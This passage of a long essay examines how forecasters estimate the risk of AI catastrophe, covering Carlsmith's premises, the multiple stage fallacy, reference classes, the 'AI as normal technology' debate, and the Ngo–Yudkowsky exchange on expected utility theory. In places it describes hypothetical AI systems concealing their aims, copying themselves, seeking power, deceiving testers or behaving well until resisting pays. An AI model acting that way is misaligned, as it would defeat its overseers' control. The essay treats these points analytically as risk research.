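The totals don't show that the two sides disagreed most about the last three premises. On the first three, the superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith, and multiplying their medians gives 42 percent against his 21 percent. On the last three, the product of their medians is 0.5 percent, while his is 25 percent, about fifty times higher. They thought developers would probably build dangerous systems, and that people would then contain the damage. Carlsmith also expected warning signs, recalls and new laws after early failures, but he was much less confident that they would be enough, because cautious developers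 might lose out to reckless ones.

Carlsmith said the reviews had changed his views somewhat, though not heavily. He had read some of the reviewers' written arguments, and few changed his mind. He was unsure how far to defer to their numbers alone, since superforecasters have proved themselves mostly on short-term questions. He had already taken into account that some thoughtful people were less worried than he was. He also regarded the sixth premise as largely a question of ethics, where forecasting skill gives no special authority.

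These are reasonable grounds for revising his estimate only slightly, but Carlsmith saw that they didn't justify leaving it unchanged. If high numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more confident, then low numbers had to make him less confident. How much less depends on how surprising the low numbers were, and he thought he would have expected them. The two sides would still disagree without the sixth premise. The superforecasters' medians for the first five premises multiply to 0.5 percent, compared with his 5.4 percent.

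### The trouble with multiplying

Yudkowsky objects generally to estimates like these, because he thinks anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. He calls this the multiple stage fallacy. His example is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver described six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him roughly even odds at each stage, or about 2 percent overall, but Trump won the nomination.

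The multiplication is valid, but people can put the wrong numbers into it. The most important error is failing to update on the earlier steps. A candidate who has passed four stages is evidently stronger than he first seemed, so his odds at the fifth should be better than even.

The same thing happens when the steps all depend on one theory. Imagine a forecaster who is evenly split between two theories of AI. If AI systems behave like agents, each of three steps towards disaster has a 90 percent chance. If they behave like tools, each has a 10 percent chance. Every step considered alone has a 50 percent chance, and three of those multiply to 12.5 percent. But once the first step has happened, the agent theory is 90 percent likely to be right, which raises the chance of the second step to 82 percent and that of the third to 89. The correct answer is

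0.50 × 0.82 × 0.89 ≈ 36 percent,

nearly three times the careless one. A forecaster who feels unsure about each premise separately may really have a single doubt, about which framework is correct, and she will have counted it three times.

People are also reluctant to give very high probabilities. If five premises each deserve 98 percent, multiplying them gives about 90 percent. Someone unwilling to go above 90 percent for any of them gets at most 59 percent. Finally, a disaster may happen even if one of the premises is false. Carlsmith accepts this and calls his estimate a lower bound, to which he would add a percentage point or two.

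Yet the same habits can make a disaster look too likely. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, put the risk above 77 percent in his review of Carlsmith's report. He argued that humanity survives only if many things go right. If five things must go right and each has an 80 percent chance, humanity's chance of survival is only 33 percent. Here, a forecaster who doesn't update the chance of each success on the earlier ones will estimate too high a risk. Whether a forecaster lists the steps to disaster or the steps to safety can therefore come from a framework, because it depends on which outcome they consider the default.

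Leaving out the steps doesn't help much, because a short argument can still depend on them. In one vivid story, a laboratory trains an AI, which conceals its aims, copies itself to other computers and takes over. Each clause adds something that has to happen, even though the story reads like a single event. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that people often rate a detailed scenario as more probable than one of its parts, which is logically impossible. Carlsmith similarly notes that compressing an argument into a few premises, or forecasting the conclusion directly, can conceal how much the conclusion requires.

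Carlsmith reworked his argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. This is weak evidence about the size of the effect because, as he says, he had got used to the original version. The superforecasters' estimates give a better hint. Their medians for the six premises multiply to only 0.2 percent, but their overall estimate was 1 percent. Part of that fivefold gap may come from multiplying medians, since the product needn't match any one person's view. Even a fivefold bias would be smaller than the difference between Drexler's and Bostrom's followers in the earlier example.

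In a more extreme case, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders in 2023 put the chance of "transformative AGI", meaning AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, by 2043 at 0.4 percent. They put the chance of finding the algorithms at 60 percent, of making AI learn faster than people at 40, of running costs below $25 an hour at 16, of cheap and capable robots at 60, and of enough chips and electricity at 46. They multiplied these by the chances of avoiding derailment through regulation (70 percent), delays caused by AI itself (90), war (70), pandemics (90) and severe depression (95).

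Even if every technical problem is solved, the five derailments limit the estimate to 38 percent. The probabilities of the technical steps multiply to about 1 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders presented each figure as conditional on the earlier ones, so their estimate already allows for some updating. But someone who believes in an intelligence explosion would update much more, because AI that learns faster than people could help design cheaper chips and better robots. Giving 80 percent to each of the four technical steps after the algorithms raises the total from 0.4 to 9 percent. Their list also sets a higher bar than Carlsmith's argument does, because it requires cheap robots, and a system could be dangerous at persuasion or computer hacking without them.

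Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that averages mislead when the probability of each step could be wrong by orders of magnitude. His best estimate of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI is about 1.6 percent, and he thinks the true risk is more likely than not to be below 3 percent. He may be right, but this gives too little reassurance because the average risk can be much higher than the typical value. If a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 1 percent. The chance of catastrophe is the ordinary average, about 5 percent, and that is the figure to use when deciding how much to spend on prevention.

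### A new technology or a new species

Forecasters who dislike long chains of reasoning often start from a reference class, but the possible classes have extremely different records. No earlier technology has taken power from humanity, so anyone who counts AI as a technology has a base rate of zero. A common correction for short records adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. With 20 past technologies, that gives 1 in 22, or 4.5 percent, and with 200 it gives 0.5 percent. The estimate depends on whether the forecaster counts only inventions as important as electricity or also minor ones such as the zip fastener.

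Forecasters can instead think of AI as a second intelligent species. Humans now control the fate of chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans, mainly because of abilities those animals lack. If more capable minds usually end up in control, a forecaster who uses humans and the other great apes as her reference class will start with a risk estimate close to 100 percent.

Carlsmith finds this comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled what happened to mice. More importantly, chimpanzees did nothing to shape human evolution, whereas people control much of how they build AI. One could add that people have bred dogs and cattle for thousands of years without losing power to them, though neither animal is more intelligent than people. Each comparison omits something that supporters of another consider essential.

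The risk depends most on how a failure would develop. A power-seeking agent would try to defeat the people containing it, whereas contamination from a reactor meltdown spreads without any such effort. If AI failures are like reactor accidents, the history of safety engineering is a good guide, and societies can learn from small disasters before large ones. But if AI systems can plan against their operators, some may behave well until resisting is worthwhile, so a long record of safe operation would be less reassuring.

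Narayanan and Kapoor chose the technology class in *AI as Normal Technology*, the essay that gave their framework its name. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word doesn't mean that AI is unimportant. They reject treating AI as "akin to a separate species", a phrase quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2025). In slides on the same work, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan explains that the thesis applies an existing theory of how innovations spread. Researchers invent a method, firms turn it into products, a few people adopt those early, and the rest of society slowly adapts. Benefits and harms come mostly from the later stages, so fast progress in a laboratory doesn't imply fast or uncontrollable effects.

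Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence includes about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Safety was a major reason, because complicated models can fail in ways that testing doesn't reveal. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. They also note that in August 2024, when 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, its use took up at most 3.5 percent of working hours. They expect people to keep control of AI through familiar means, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what each system can access.

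The AI Futures Project replied in 2025 that these examples came from the most cautious institutions, while the boldest users would determine the pace. It cited a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. The users who matter most in its scenario are AI laboratories, governments and armed forces, and a laboratory can use its own system for research however cautious hospitals are.

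The AI Futures Project also disputed the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor place on AI's abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that self-driving cars took two decades because real-world learning is slow and mistakes have serious consequences. The AI Futures Project pointed out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay may reflect how inefficiently current systems learn from data. Narayanan and Kapoor had also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project replied that they had no reason to place the limit at the human level, when human records keep being broken. This is a fair point about what is possible, but it doesn't show how soon a system will pass that level or how much power the system would gain.

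The adoption statistics do little to settle the dispute, which depends on whether capable systems will pursue goals of their own and evade control. Neither set of figures measures that. A chatbot that doctors adopt quickly can still be a tool, and hospitals might wait decades to adopt an AI system that has already become dangerous inside a laboratory. *AI is not normal technology*, a later critique, suggests that the thesis is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, but even if that's correct, it doesn't show whether the thesis is true.

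### Whether governments should use these probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that others will choose different reference classes. In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they conclude that governments should not act on the resulting numbers. A state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they can examine, and they think a forecaster can justify a number only by counting similar cases, deriving it from a reliable model, or asking people to trust her judgement.

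Insurers can count car accidents, and astronomers can estimate the risk from a large asteroid by combining physics with thousands of observed small impacts. AI catastrophe has no comparable record or model, so forecasters rely on judgement, and their estimates differ enormously. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, high estimates from AI experts were at least 100 times as large as low estimates from superforecasters.

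A track record can't easily show whom to trust, either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1 percent. Her forecast for a one-in-a-million event is 10,000 times too high, yet this worsens her expected Brier score on that event by only about 0.0001. If the true probabilities in the test are spread evenly between 0 and 1, reliably identifying the better forecaster would take on the order of a trillion questions.

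This result depends on the mix of questions. On 300 questions about one-in-a-million events, a forecaster who says 1 percent each time expects about three to happen. If her figures were right, there would be only a 5 percent chance that none did. So a test designed for rare events could reveal her overestimates quite quickly. It would not answer their more basic objection, that someone good at judging the chance of earthquakes or coups may have no skill at judging the chance of an AI takeover.

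They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to study its risks. When Lina Khan, then chair of America's Federal Trade Commission, described her 15 percent estimate of AI doom as optimistic, they thought an optimistic estimate would be about a thousand times lower. They do not object to forecasting AI milestones, because forecasters can build up a track record on them. They favour policies that would help across a range of risk estimates, even if the true risk is negligible.

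One reader answered that uncertainty is also a problem for arguments against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which is itself a probability judgement without a reference class. The reader added that policies should also work well if the risk turns out to be high. This is hard to dispute, because a government that does nothing is also acting on an estimate. For example, a rule that would halve the risk, and whose downsides are as bad as a 0.1 percent chance of the catastrophe, is worth adopting if the risk is above 0.2 percent. Carlsmith's 5 percent and the superforecasters' 1 percent are both above that threshold, so their disagreement doesn't affect this decision, but a dispute over whether the risk is 1 percent or 0.01 percent does.

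Narayanan and Kapoor and the AI Futures Project also disagreed about what Narayanan and Kapoor call speculative risks, where the true risk may be zero and research could find out whether it is. Narayanan and Kapoor include catastrophic misalignment in this category but not nuclear war. The AI Futures Project objected that forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates of the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 percent, and two skilled teams had differed tenfold over the yearly risk of dying in one. The AI Futures Project saw AI as a harder case of the same problem.

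It also recalled March 2020, when the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps on Covid-19. One extrapolated the virus's exponential growth. The other relied on base rates, and Cowen cited Tetlock's work in support of that approach. The first camp was right. The AI Futures Project concedes that many other alarms proved false, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910, and says it asks only that people not treat deep uncertainty as proof of safety. Covid-19 supports that request, but it can't show how often alarming theories predict better than base rates, which would require counting the false alarms as well.

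Another reader of the essay raised a problem that affects everyone who uses these numbers. AI risk has no baseline without intervention, because developers build the systems and also try to make them controllable. Astronomers, by contrast, can estimate the danger from an asteroid if nobody intervenes, and then work out the value of deflecting it. The superforecasters' 1 percent appears to assume a strong human response to early failures. If a government relaxed because of this estimate, it would weaken the response that made the estimate low.

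### Worldviews and wording

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their position can sound almost like a tautology, and that opposing worldviews can each seem that way to the people who hold them. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two similarly opposed clusters of beliefs. Experts who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that people could always switch off a misbehaving system. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect it to have drives for self-preservation and to want researchers to take catastrophe seriously.

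The division is real, but the two sides overlap. In the full sample, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks were generally overstated. These figures total 120 percent, so at least roughly a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both.

Field suspects that many sceptics don't know the arguments for AI risk. Only 21 percent of the experts surveyed knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and those who did were less likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. People who are already worried may also be more likely to read about AI safety. Safety researchers made up 9 percent of the sample and came mostly from one fellowship programme, and only about a tenth of the people invited took part. Participants'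 views barely changed after they read a short text about AI risk. This is slight evidence against Field's explanation, though a few minutes' reading is a weak test of it.

A person's answer also depends on the exact question. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report gave an 80 percent chance that the power-relevant planning systems it describes would be feasible by 2070, but only a 40 percent chance that AGI would exist by then. Both answers can be right because the definitions differ, though Carlsmith wondered whether the definitions differ enough to justify such a large gap.

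Other differences can't be justified. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was 5 percent. When another group was asked about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI, their median was 10 percent. That is only one way the outcome could happen, so its probability can't be higher. Naming a cause seems to have made the disaster easier to imagine, as in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments.

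The scale on which people answer can greatly change their estimates. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5 percent. Others saw examples of very unlikely events and answered in the form "1 in X", and their median was about 1 in 15 million. The effect is probably much smaller for superforecasters and specialists, who have more practice with small probabilities. But when a survey of the public finds a 5 percent risk of extinction, the figure may mostly reflect that people asked for a percentage seldom think of answers far below 1 percent.

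## Arguments for and against trusting a broad theory before it has been tested

Nobody has yet built the kind of AI that Bostrom and Carlsmith wrote about, so forecasters who use theories about it have to decide how far to trust them before anyone can test them directly. Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed this problem in a September 2021 conversation. While arguing about whether powerful AI would be dangerous, they found that they disagreed about what could justify the theory behind Yudkowsky's answer.

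### Theories simple enough to trust

In this conversation Yudkowsky relied on expected utility theory, an account of how an agent chooses between plans. The agent scores each plan by multiplying how much it wants an outcome by how likely the plan is to bring that outcome about. A plan with a 50 percent chance of an outcome worth 10 scores 5, so the agent prefers it to a plan that is certain to bring about an outcome worth 4.

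A standard argument for the theory is that anyone who breaks its rules can lose money for nothing. Suppose a woman prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay 10 pence to swap a drink for one she likes better. If she starts with juice, a trader can charge her to swap it for coffee, then the coffee for tea, then the tea for juice. She then has juice again and is 30 pence poorer. No set of scores could describe her preferences, because tea would have to score higher than itself. Yudkowsky suggested that people could learn the theory by working out a few dozen such traps.

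Yudkowsky thought that a pattern this simple would hold far outside the cases in which people first noticed it. Evolution shaped the human brain for life on the savanna, yet people used it to fly to the Moon. He considered the Apollo programme much deeper evidence for the theory than anything in economics, because the ability to find a path to a goal had carried over to problems unlike any that produced it. He expected that an AI trained until it could solve many new problems would probably weigh outcomes and probabilities in roughly the way the theory describes. In Shah and Yudkowsky, the safety researcher Rohin Shah summarised the danger by saying that developers select systems for impressive results, which doesn't determine what goals the systems pursue, so instrumental convergence makes them dangerous by default.

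Ngo asked what successful predictions people had made with the theory. Yudkowsky answered that there were few new ones, because common sense already covers most of what the theory implies. For example, someone who wants money will look for a way round a regulation that stops them from making it. He compared the theory with evolutionary psychology, which explains human behaviour by its past effects on survival and reproduction. Evolutionary psychology predicts that people will enjoy sex. A sceptic may dismiss this as obvious, but it is still evidence for evolutionary psychology, because people might have enjoyed rolling down hills instead.

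Yudkowsky also thought that nobody could meet Ngo's demand for AGI. He argued that researchers have only two major examples of general problem-solving processes, natural selection and human beings, and have already seen the results of both. They can either reason about those two as well as possible or profess humility and then rely on unstated theories.

He didn't claim the certainty of physics, however. He said that if this were a matter of thermodynamics, he would call the other side's proposal a perpetual-motion machine and the debate would be over. He reserves that confidence for detailed formal theories that people have used to make detailed, correct predictions in advance. Without such a theory, he reasons as best he can, as he would if he were lost in a forest and trying to work out which way is north. So by his own account, his theory of AI doesn't justify the confidence he would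 have in thermodynamics. A forecaster could agree with all this and still conclude that the theory should inform her estimate without determining it.

### What advance predictions are for

Ngo agreed that a theory deserves some credit for fitting known facts. But people have often overestimated how strongly such facts favour an elegant theory, and he thought advance predictions were nearly the only reliable protection against this mistake. Someone who already knows the answer can adjust a derivation until it comes out right, perhaps without noticing. When Ngo remarked that any theory can be made to fit, Yudkowsky replied that this happens only when someone derives the predictions wrongly. Ngo answered that they were trying to find out whether Yudkowsky had derived his own predictions wrongly.

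In the discussion that followed, Ngo wrote that most theories meant to unify many fields never become precise enough to be wrong and work better as metaphors. He gave the example of applying fluid dynamics to the economy. Money flows and markets can be turbulent, but it is unclear what the pressure of an economy would be, so he would hardly know how to explain why the theory was wrong. He accepted that expected utility is well defined in limited, artificial cases, such as a bet with known odds, but doubted that it was still a theory, rather than a set of vague intuitions, when people applied it to everything else.

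One of Ngo's examples was the claim that AGI is the next stage of capitalism. A critic might object that an AI that killed everyone would end competition. The theorist could answer that capitalism was always becoming more destructive or, like Marx, that it contained the seeds of its own destruction. Lukas Gloor, who had raised the critic's objection, thought that people who reason well can see when such an answer is a dodge. Ngo was happy for Yudkowsky to trust his own judgement in this way, but pointed out that outsiders who don't share it need other evidence. Yudkowsky had also used capitalism as an example of an empty theory, one that people use to explain everything wrong with the world. Both he and Ngo wanted to exclude theories of this sort, but they disagreed about whether anyone could reliably recognise them without a test.

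Yudkowsky replied, in comments reprinted in Shah and Yudkowsky, that Ngo was confusing claims about the world with mathematics. Newton's theory of gravity is a claim about the world, which astronomers confirmed when they used it to find Neptune, while probability theory is mathematics. Yudkowsky argued that astronomers don't need proof that calculus is powerful before using it, but should ask whether the planets follow Newton's particular equations. Ngo answered that he first needed to know whether Yudkowsky's idea made sense at all. He compared it with the investor George Soros's theory of reflexivity, in which beliefs about a market change the market. Ngo couldn't tell what that theory implied in a new case, and he asked for advance predictions for the same reason that people ask each other to bet.

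Yudkowsky is right that a theorem needs no experiment. But whether a trained neural network will behave like the agent in the theorem is a factual question, and the danger depends on the answer. By his own standard, people should find out how closely AI resembles that agent, and successful predictions about AI would be good evidence of a close resemblance.

Yudkowsky had few advance predictions to offer. When he and Ngo returned to the subject in a later session, he couldn't recall any particular prediction he had made between 2008 and 2015 about what AI would do before AGI. He credited Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, with something like an advance prediction of GPT-3's abilities, and counted this as some evidence for Amodei's view. Yudkowsky said he can rarely make such predictions from his own theory.

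Yudkowsky named one feat he thought impossible without the world ending, which was getting an AI to make two strawberries identical down to their cells. A forecaster can't wait for the result of that test. In the nearer term, he said he would be very pleasantly surprised if the world spent five years using AI that could dramatically raise economic output, but that no single principle ruled this out.

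Ngo had asked Yudkowsky for his view of an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expected AI progress to be gradual. Yudkowsky fairly complained that much of the essay explained why its theories shouldn't have to account even for the speed of human evolution, and that Ngo hadn't objected. In Shah and Yudkowsky, he also accused optimists of being vague about what their AI would do. They might describe an AI that only helps people. If a critic doubts its power, they imagine it designing molecular factories, and if the critic doubts its safety, they imagine it giving a mathematician a hint. Once they have to say which job the AI does, it may no longer be both powerful and safe. Ngo's demand for predictions is therefore as useful against optimistic theories as against pessimistic ones.

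### A prediction about bacteria

In the comments under Ngo and Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher John Wentworth met Ngo's demand for an advance prediction, though his was about bacteria rather than AI. He used utility theory to make it and had seen no experiments on the question.

A bacterium can often turn one substance into another and back again, depending on which is scarce. Wentworth predicted that at any moment one could assign a value to every substance in the cell, including those that carry energy, such that the cell suppresses any reaction that turns more value into less. Suppose that turning A into B uses up a unit of energy, and that turning B back into A doesn't recover it. A cell that ran both reactions at once would need

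value of A + value of energy ≤ value of B

value of B ≤ value of A

Both can be true only if energy is worth nothing or less. Energy is valuable to a cell, so the cell should never run both reactions together. The same reasoning rules out longer loops and explains what was wrong with the tea drinker's preferences.

This prediction involves no probabilities, but Wentworth sketched another that does, about resources that an organism stores, such as fat. If a unit of fat is worth 10 in a famine and 2 in times of plenty, an organism that treats stored fat as worth 4 is acting as if a famine had a 25 percent chance. If a unit of some other reserve is worth 6 in a famine and 2 in plenty, the organism should treat it as worth 3. Treating it as worth 4 would imply a 50 percent chance of famine, which contradicts how the organism treats fat.

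Wentworth allowed for exceptions, since cells sometimes burn energy to keep a substance at a fixed level or to respond quickly to a change, and his simple version of the theory ignores the value of doing so. If biologists found a cell running a wasteful loop, he would expect them to find a purpose for the waste. The commenter adamShimi objected that the theory then seemed to survive even when its predictions failed. Wentworth replied that if biologists looked into the anomaly and found no purpose, it would be "a very big strike against expected utility theory".

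This is a real test, although a biologist who had never heard of expected utility would also expect natural selection to reduce waste. The theory adds the prediction that a single set of values should fit all of the cell's reactions at once. Even if one does, the finding would be about organisms that evolution has refined over billions of years, and a neural network trained for a few months may be much less consistent.

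### A sound theory about the wrong subject

Yudkowsky described how a theory can be right and still mislead a forecaster. When he debated Robin Hanson in 2008 about how quickly AI would advance, he relied mostly on recursive self-improvement, the loop behind Good's intelligence explosion. Deep learning then produced powerful systems because developers used far more computation, without any AI improving itself. In Ngo and Yudkowsky, he called his old case a correct argument about the wrong subject matter. He compared it to worrying about how an app will cope with a million users when the company is about to fail because it can't hire enough programmers.

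Ngo replied that the argument relied on an unstated premise that nothing else would make self-improvement less important, and that with this premise included, the argument was wrong. Yudkowsky accepted this and said that people should learn to state such premises. But he still believed that a sufficiently capable AI would improve itself very quickly, and that deep learning hadn't shown otherwise.

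An unstated premise can affect a forecast more than the theory does. Suppose a forecaster is 90 percent sure that self-improvement would be explosive once it started, but gives only a 40 percent chance that it will start before something else has decided the outcome. The chance of an explosion early enough to affect the outcome is then 36 percent, and conclusive proof of the theory would raise it only to 40 percent.

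Thermodynamics has limits of this kind too. Another commenter, Vaniver, gave as an example of a deep theory the rule that no engine can be more efficient than a Carnot engine, an idealised machine that turns heat into work. Someone corrected him, because the rule covers only heat engines. The highest possible efficiency of a heat engine is

1 − (temperature of the cold side ÷ temperature of the hot side),

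with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine working between 600 and 300 kelvin can therefore turn at most half of the heat it takes in into work. A good electric motor turns over 90 percent of its electrical energy into work and breaks no law, because it isn't a heat engine. Anyone who applied the Carnot limit to the motor would make a large error with a perfectly good theory.

adamShimi thought that people could make the same kind of objection about AI. Evolution, for instance, may not be the right theory to use, given how developers build these systems. A commenter called dxu answered that a critic who says this has to name a feature of AI that breaks the comparison and show that it undermines the conclusion. Ngo thought this put the burden of proof on the wrong side. If theorists didn't first have to show why a comparison holds, people would also have to accept theories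 that link AGI with capitalism, symbolic logic or ethics.

Ngo did name such a feature. In Ngo and Yudkowsky he said he had once found it fairly convincing that AI would advance suddenly because humans had. After looking into the details, he concluded that the human advance came partly from a sharp cultural shift, which wouldn't happen when developers train AI. Yudkowsky replied that AI has advantages that brains lack, since developers can run more and more of it, for example. Yudkowsky had just argued that learning any specifics about AGI would make biological anchors look worse, and that people should therefore doubt them already. The logic is sound, since anyone who can foresee which way new information will move her estimate should move it now. But it requires reliably judging what the new information will be, and here Ngo had moved away from Yudkowsky's position after learning the details.

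Agreement about the theory wouldn't end the dispute. In Shah and Yudkowsky, Shah accepted that plans with a very large effect on the world require reasoning about consequences, that this reasoning is frightening, and that developers will build systems capable of it. He was still more optimistic than Yudkowsky. He thought an AI that only proposes plans might be safe until its plans become too complicated for people to understand, and that it might acquire good enough goals without much effort from its developers. He also expected some cooperation to avoid the riskiest projects. Forecasters can't derive the chances of any of these from expected utility theory, so they have to estimate them in some other way.

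### When the true theory is missing

Everyone in this debate was comparing theories that somebody had already thought of. Nuño Sempere, the forecaster who wrote the *Memo on the grain of truth problem*, worries about the others. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a theory A after an observation B:

P(A | B) = P(A) × P(B | A) ÷ P(B)

If a forecaster has never considered theory A, P(A) is in effect zero, and so is the right-hand side of Bayes' rule, P(B|A)P(A)/P(B). If B is nearly impossible under all the theories she has considered, P(B) is also close to zero, and the rule breaks down.

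Take two theories that Sempere thinks have failed, Drexler's many specialised systems and Bostrom's single agent. His view is that developers instead produced general-purpose language models that people use mainly as tools. Imagine a forecaster who has considered only the theories of Drexler and Bostrom and gives each 50 percent. In each of the next three years, the best new system is a single model that does many unrelated jobs. She gives this a 5 percent chance in any year if Drexler is right and 20 percent if Bostrom is. On the missing theory the chance would have been 90 percent. (I.e. 5, 20 and 90 are invented figures, and the sum treats the years as independent.)

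| Years of evidence | Drexler | Bostrom | Drexler, if she includes the missing theory | Bostrom, if she includes it | Missing theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% |
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 18.6% | 74.6% | 6.8% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 94.1% | 4.2% | 68.0% | 27.8% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 98.5% | 0.5% | 35.0% | 64.4% |

If she considers only two theories, she becomes almost certain of Bostrom's, even though something happened every year that his theory had made unlikely. His theory gained because the other one predicted events even less well. If she had also given the true theory a 1 percent chance at the start, she would have considered it the most likely by the third year.

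She does have a warning sign, because before the first year her two theories together gave only about a 0.4 percent chance to what then happened. Watching for such low figures is one of several mathematical remedies Sempere mentions. These remedies may require a fully specified model, like the one in this example, and he says they often don't transfer well to forecasting by judgement.

She could also have set aside 10 percent probability for "something else". If she guessed that each observation had a 50 percent chance under an unknown theory, she would be 77 percent sure after three years that both of her theories were wrong. But the 50 percent figure would be arbitrary, and she still wouldn't know what to expect next.

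Another remedy is to search harder for the missing theory. Sempere warns that long lists of possibilities become either messy or too abstract, and that events may not fit the categories. For example, a forecaster who has listed an attack on Iran's nuclear programme may not know whether a strike on a plastics factory counts. Sempere thinks observing the world very closely is a much better way to find new theories, but it takes a lot of work. Stating the limits of each model takes less work, though it doesn't reveal what is missing.

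His last suggestion is to accept that surprises will come and prepare to act quickly. That is demanding too, and he suspects that research communities may have forgotten how to act in the real world. It also works only if a surprise leaves time to respond, and there might be very little if Good was right about an intelligence explosion. A forecaster who relies on fast reactions is therefore already betting that Good was wrong.

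Yudkowsky expects surprises as well. He told Ngo that people should prepare for a "miracle" they hadn't thought of, although he put the chance that one would save humanity below 10 percent. He objects to counting on a particular surprise that happens to help. An unknown theory could imply more or less danger than the known ones, so the grain of truth problem is a reason for both optimistic and pessimistic forecasters to be less confident.

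### Learning from existing systems

Some critics think abstract arguments deserve very little weight, citing the philosopher David Hume's view that people learn what causes what from experience and can't discover it by reasoning alone. Nobody has any experience of a machine more capable than people, so on this view nobody can work out in advance what it would do. Long arguments are especially weak because something unforeseen is likely to invalidate one of the steps. Anthropic has taken a milder position. It has said that even the near-term behaviour of AI systems is very hard to predict and that later systems seem harder still to predict from theory, so it spreads its safety research across several possibilities and expects to adjust as evidence comes in.

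The history of general relativity, one of Yudkowsky's favourite examples, gives the empiricists some support. He has praised Einstein for being confident in the theory before astronomers had tested its new predictions. Einstein's principles let him discard an enormous number of possible theories, but he also spent more than a year on a wrong version, and its failure to match the orbit of Mercury helped persuade him to abandon it. People who theorise about superhuman AI have no comparable observation to check their theories against.

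However, evidence about present systems can't replace theory, because forecasters need some theory to decide what that evidence implies about future systems. Suppose a laboratory tests a model 1,000 times and never catches it deceiving anyone. If the tests are a fair sample of real use, the laboratory can be 95 percent confident that the model deceives people less than about 0.3 percent of the time. To apply that figure to next year's model, the laboratory has to assume that whatever prevented deception will still be there, and no number of tests on the present model can show this. Hume himself argued that experience can't prove that the future will resemble the past.

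Empiricists often advise people to be more uncertain about AI risk, which should apply to confident sceptics as well as pessimists. If a forecaster thinks there is a 10 percent chance that later evidence will justify estimating the risk of catastrophe at 5 percent, her estimate today must be at least 0.5 percent. Someone whose estimate is 0.01 percent must believe there is at most a 0.2 percent chance of ever seeing such evidence. That is a strong claim about future research and would need a theory to support it.

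### Forecasts without explanations

Forecasters can also rely on judgement instead of a broad theory. Yudkowsky himself remarked that superforecasters make well-calibrated predictions about murky political questions, often without a theory they could set out. But a probability alone doesn't give other people a model of the world. When Google DeepMind published professional forecasts of when AI would acquire certain dangerous abilities, it listed a few points of disagreement but no complete argument that a reader could examine. Tournaments encourage this habit, since few participants can spend long on any one of the dozens of questions that organisers need to identify the best forecasters.

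Tyler Cowen has made a similar complaint about people who predict catastrophe. He argued that if the risk is even 30 percent, somebody should be able to model how the disaster would happen and submit the model for peer review.

Explanations can also change the estimate. Imagine that three analysts each give a 70 percent chance that a wanted man is in a certain house, and that without their evidence the chance would be 50 percent. If all three relied on the same informant, the right answer is still 70 percent. If each had independent evidence, each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3, and together they give

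(7/3)³ ≈ 12.7 to 1, or about 93 percent.

Choosing between 70 and 93 percent requires knowing the analysts' reasons. AI forecasters mostly read the same papers and look at the same trends, so ten who agree probably provide much less than ten times the evidence of one.

A forecast can be useful without an explanation. People don't need a meteorologist's model to decide whether to take an umbrella, and a sudden change in a forecast can alert them to news they missed. An explanation also doesn't guarantee accuracy, as Cotra's report showed. But her critics couldn't have found the faulty growth rate if she had published only a date.

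Yudkowsky has explained his view at length, but he hasn't given readers all of his reasons or numbers. He told Ngo that if he had a probability for being saved by a miracle, he would probably not publish it. In Ngo and Yudkowsky, he also said he had specific ideas about how to build AGI but faced a dilemma about using them in an argument, since publishing them would be dangerous if they were right and the argument would be unsound if they were wrong. His caution may well be justified, but a forecaster can't check ideas she hasn't seen, so she should move her estimate less than she would if she could check them.

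## Tetlock's study of experts: foxes and hedgehogs

Outsiders can't check all of Yudkowsky's reasons, but they can ask how well people who reason from one big theory have forecast other things. The best-known evidence comes from Philip Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He began the research in the 1980s, after watching political advisers explain away their mistakes about the Soviet Union. As Tetlock recalled in his 2007 talk, liberals had been sure that Ronald Reagan was a dangerous idiot, and conservatives had been sure that the Soviet Union was permanent. Neither camp turned out to be right, and neither seemed to learn from this, so he decided to record experts' forecasts and check them against what happened.

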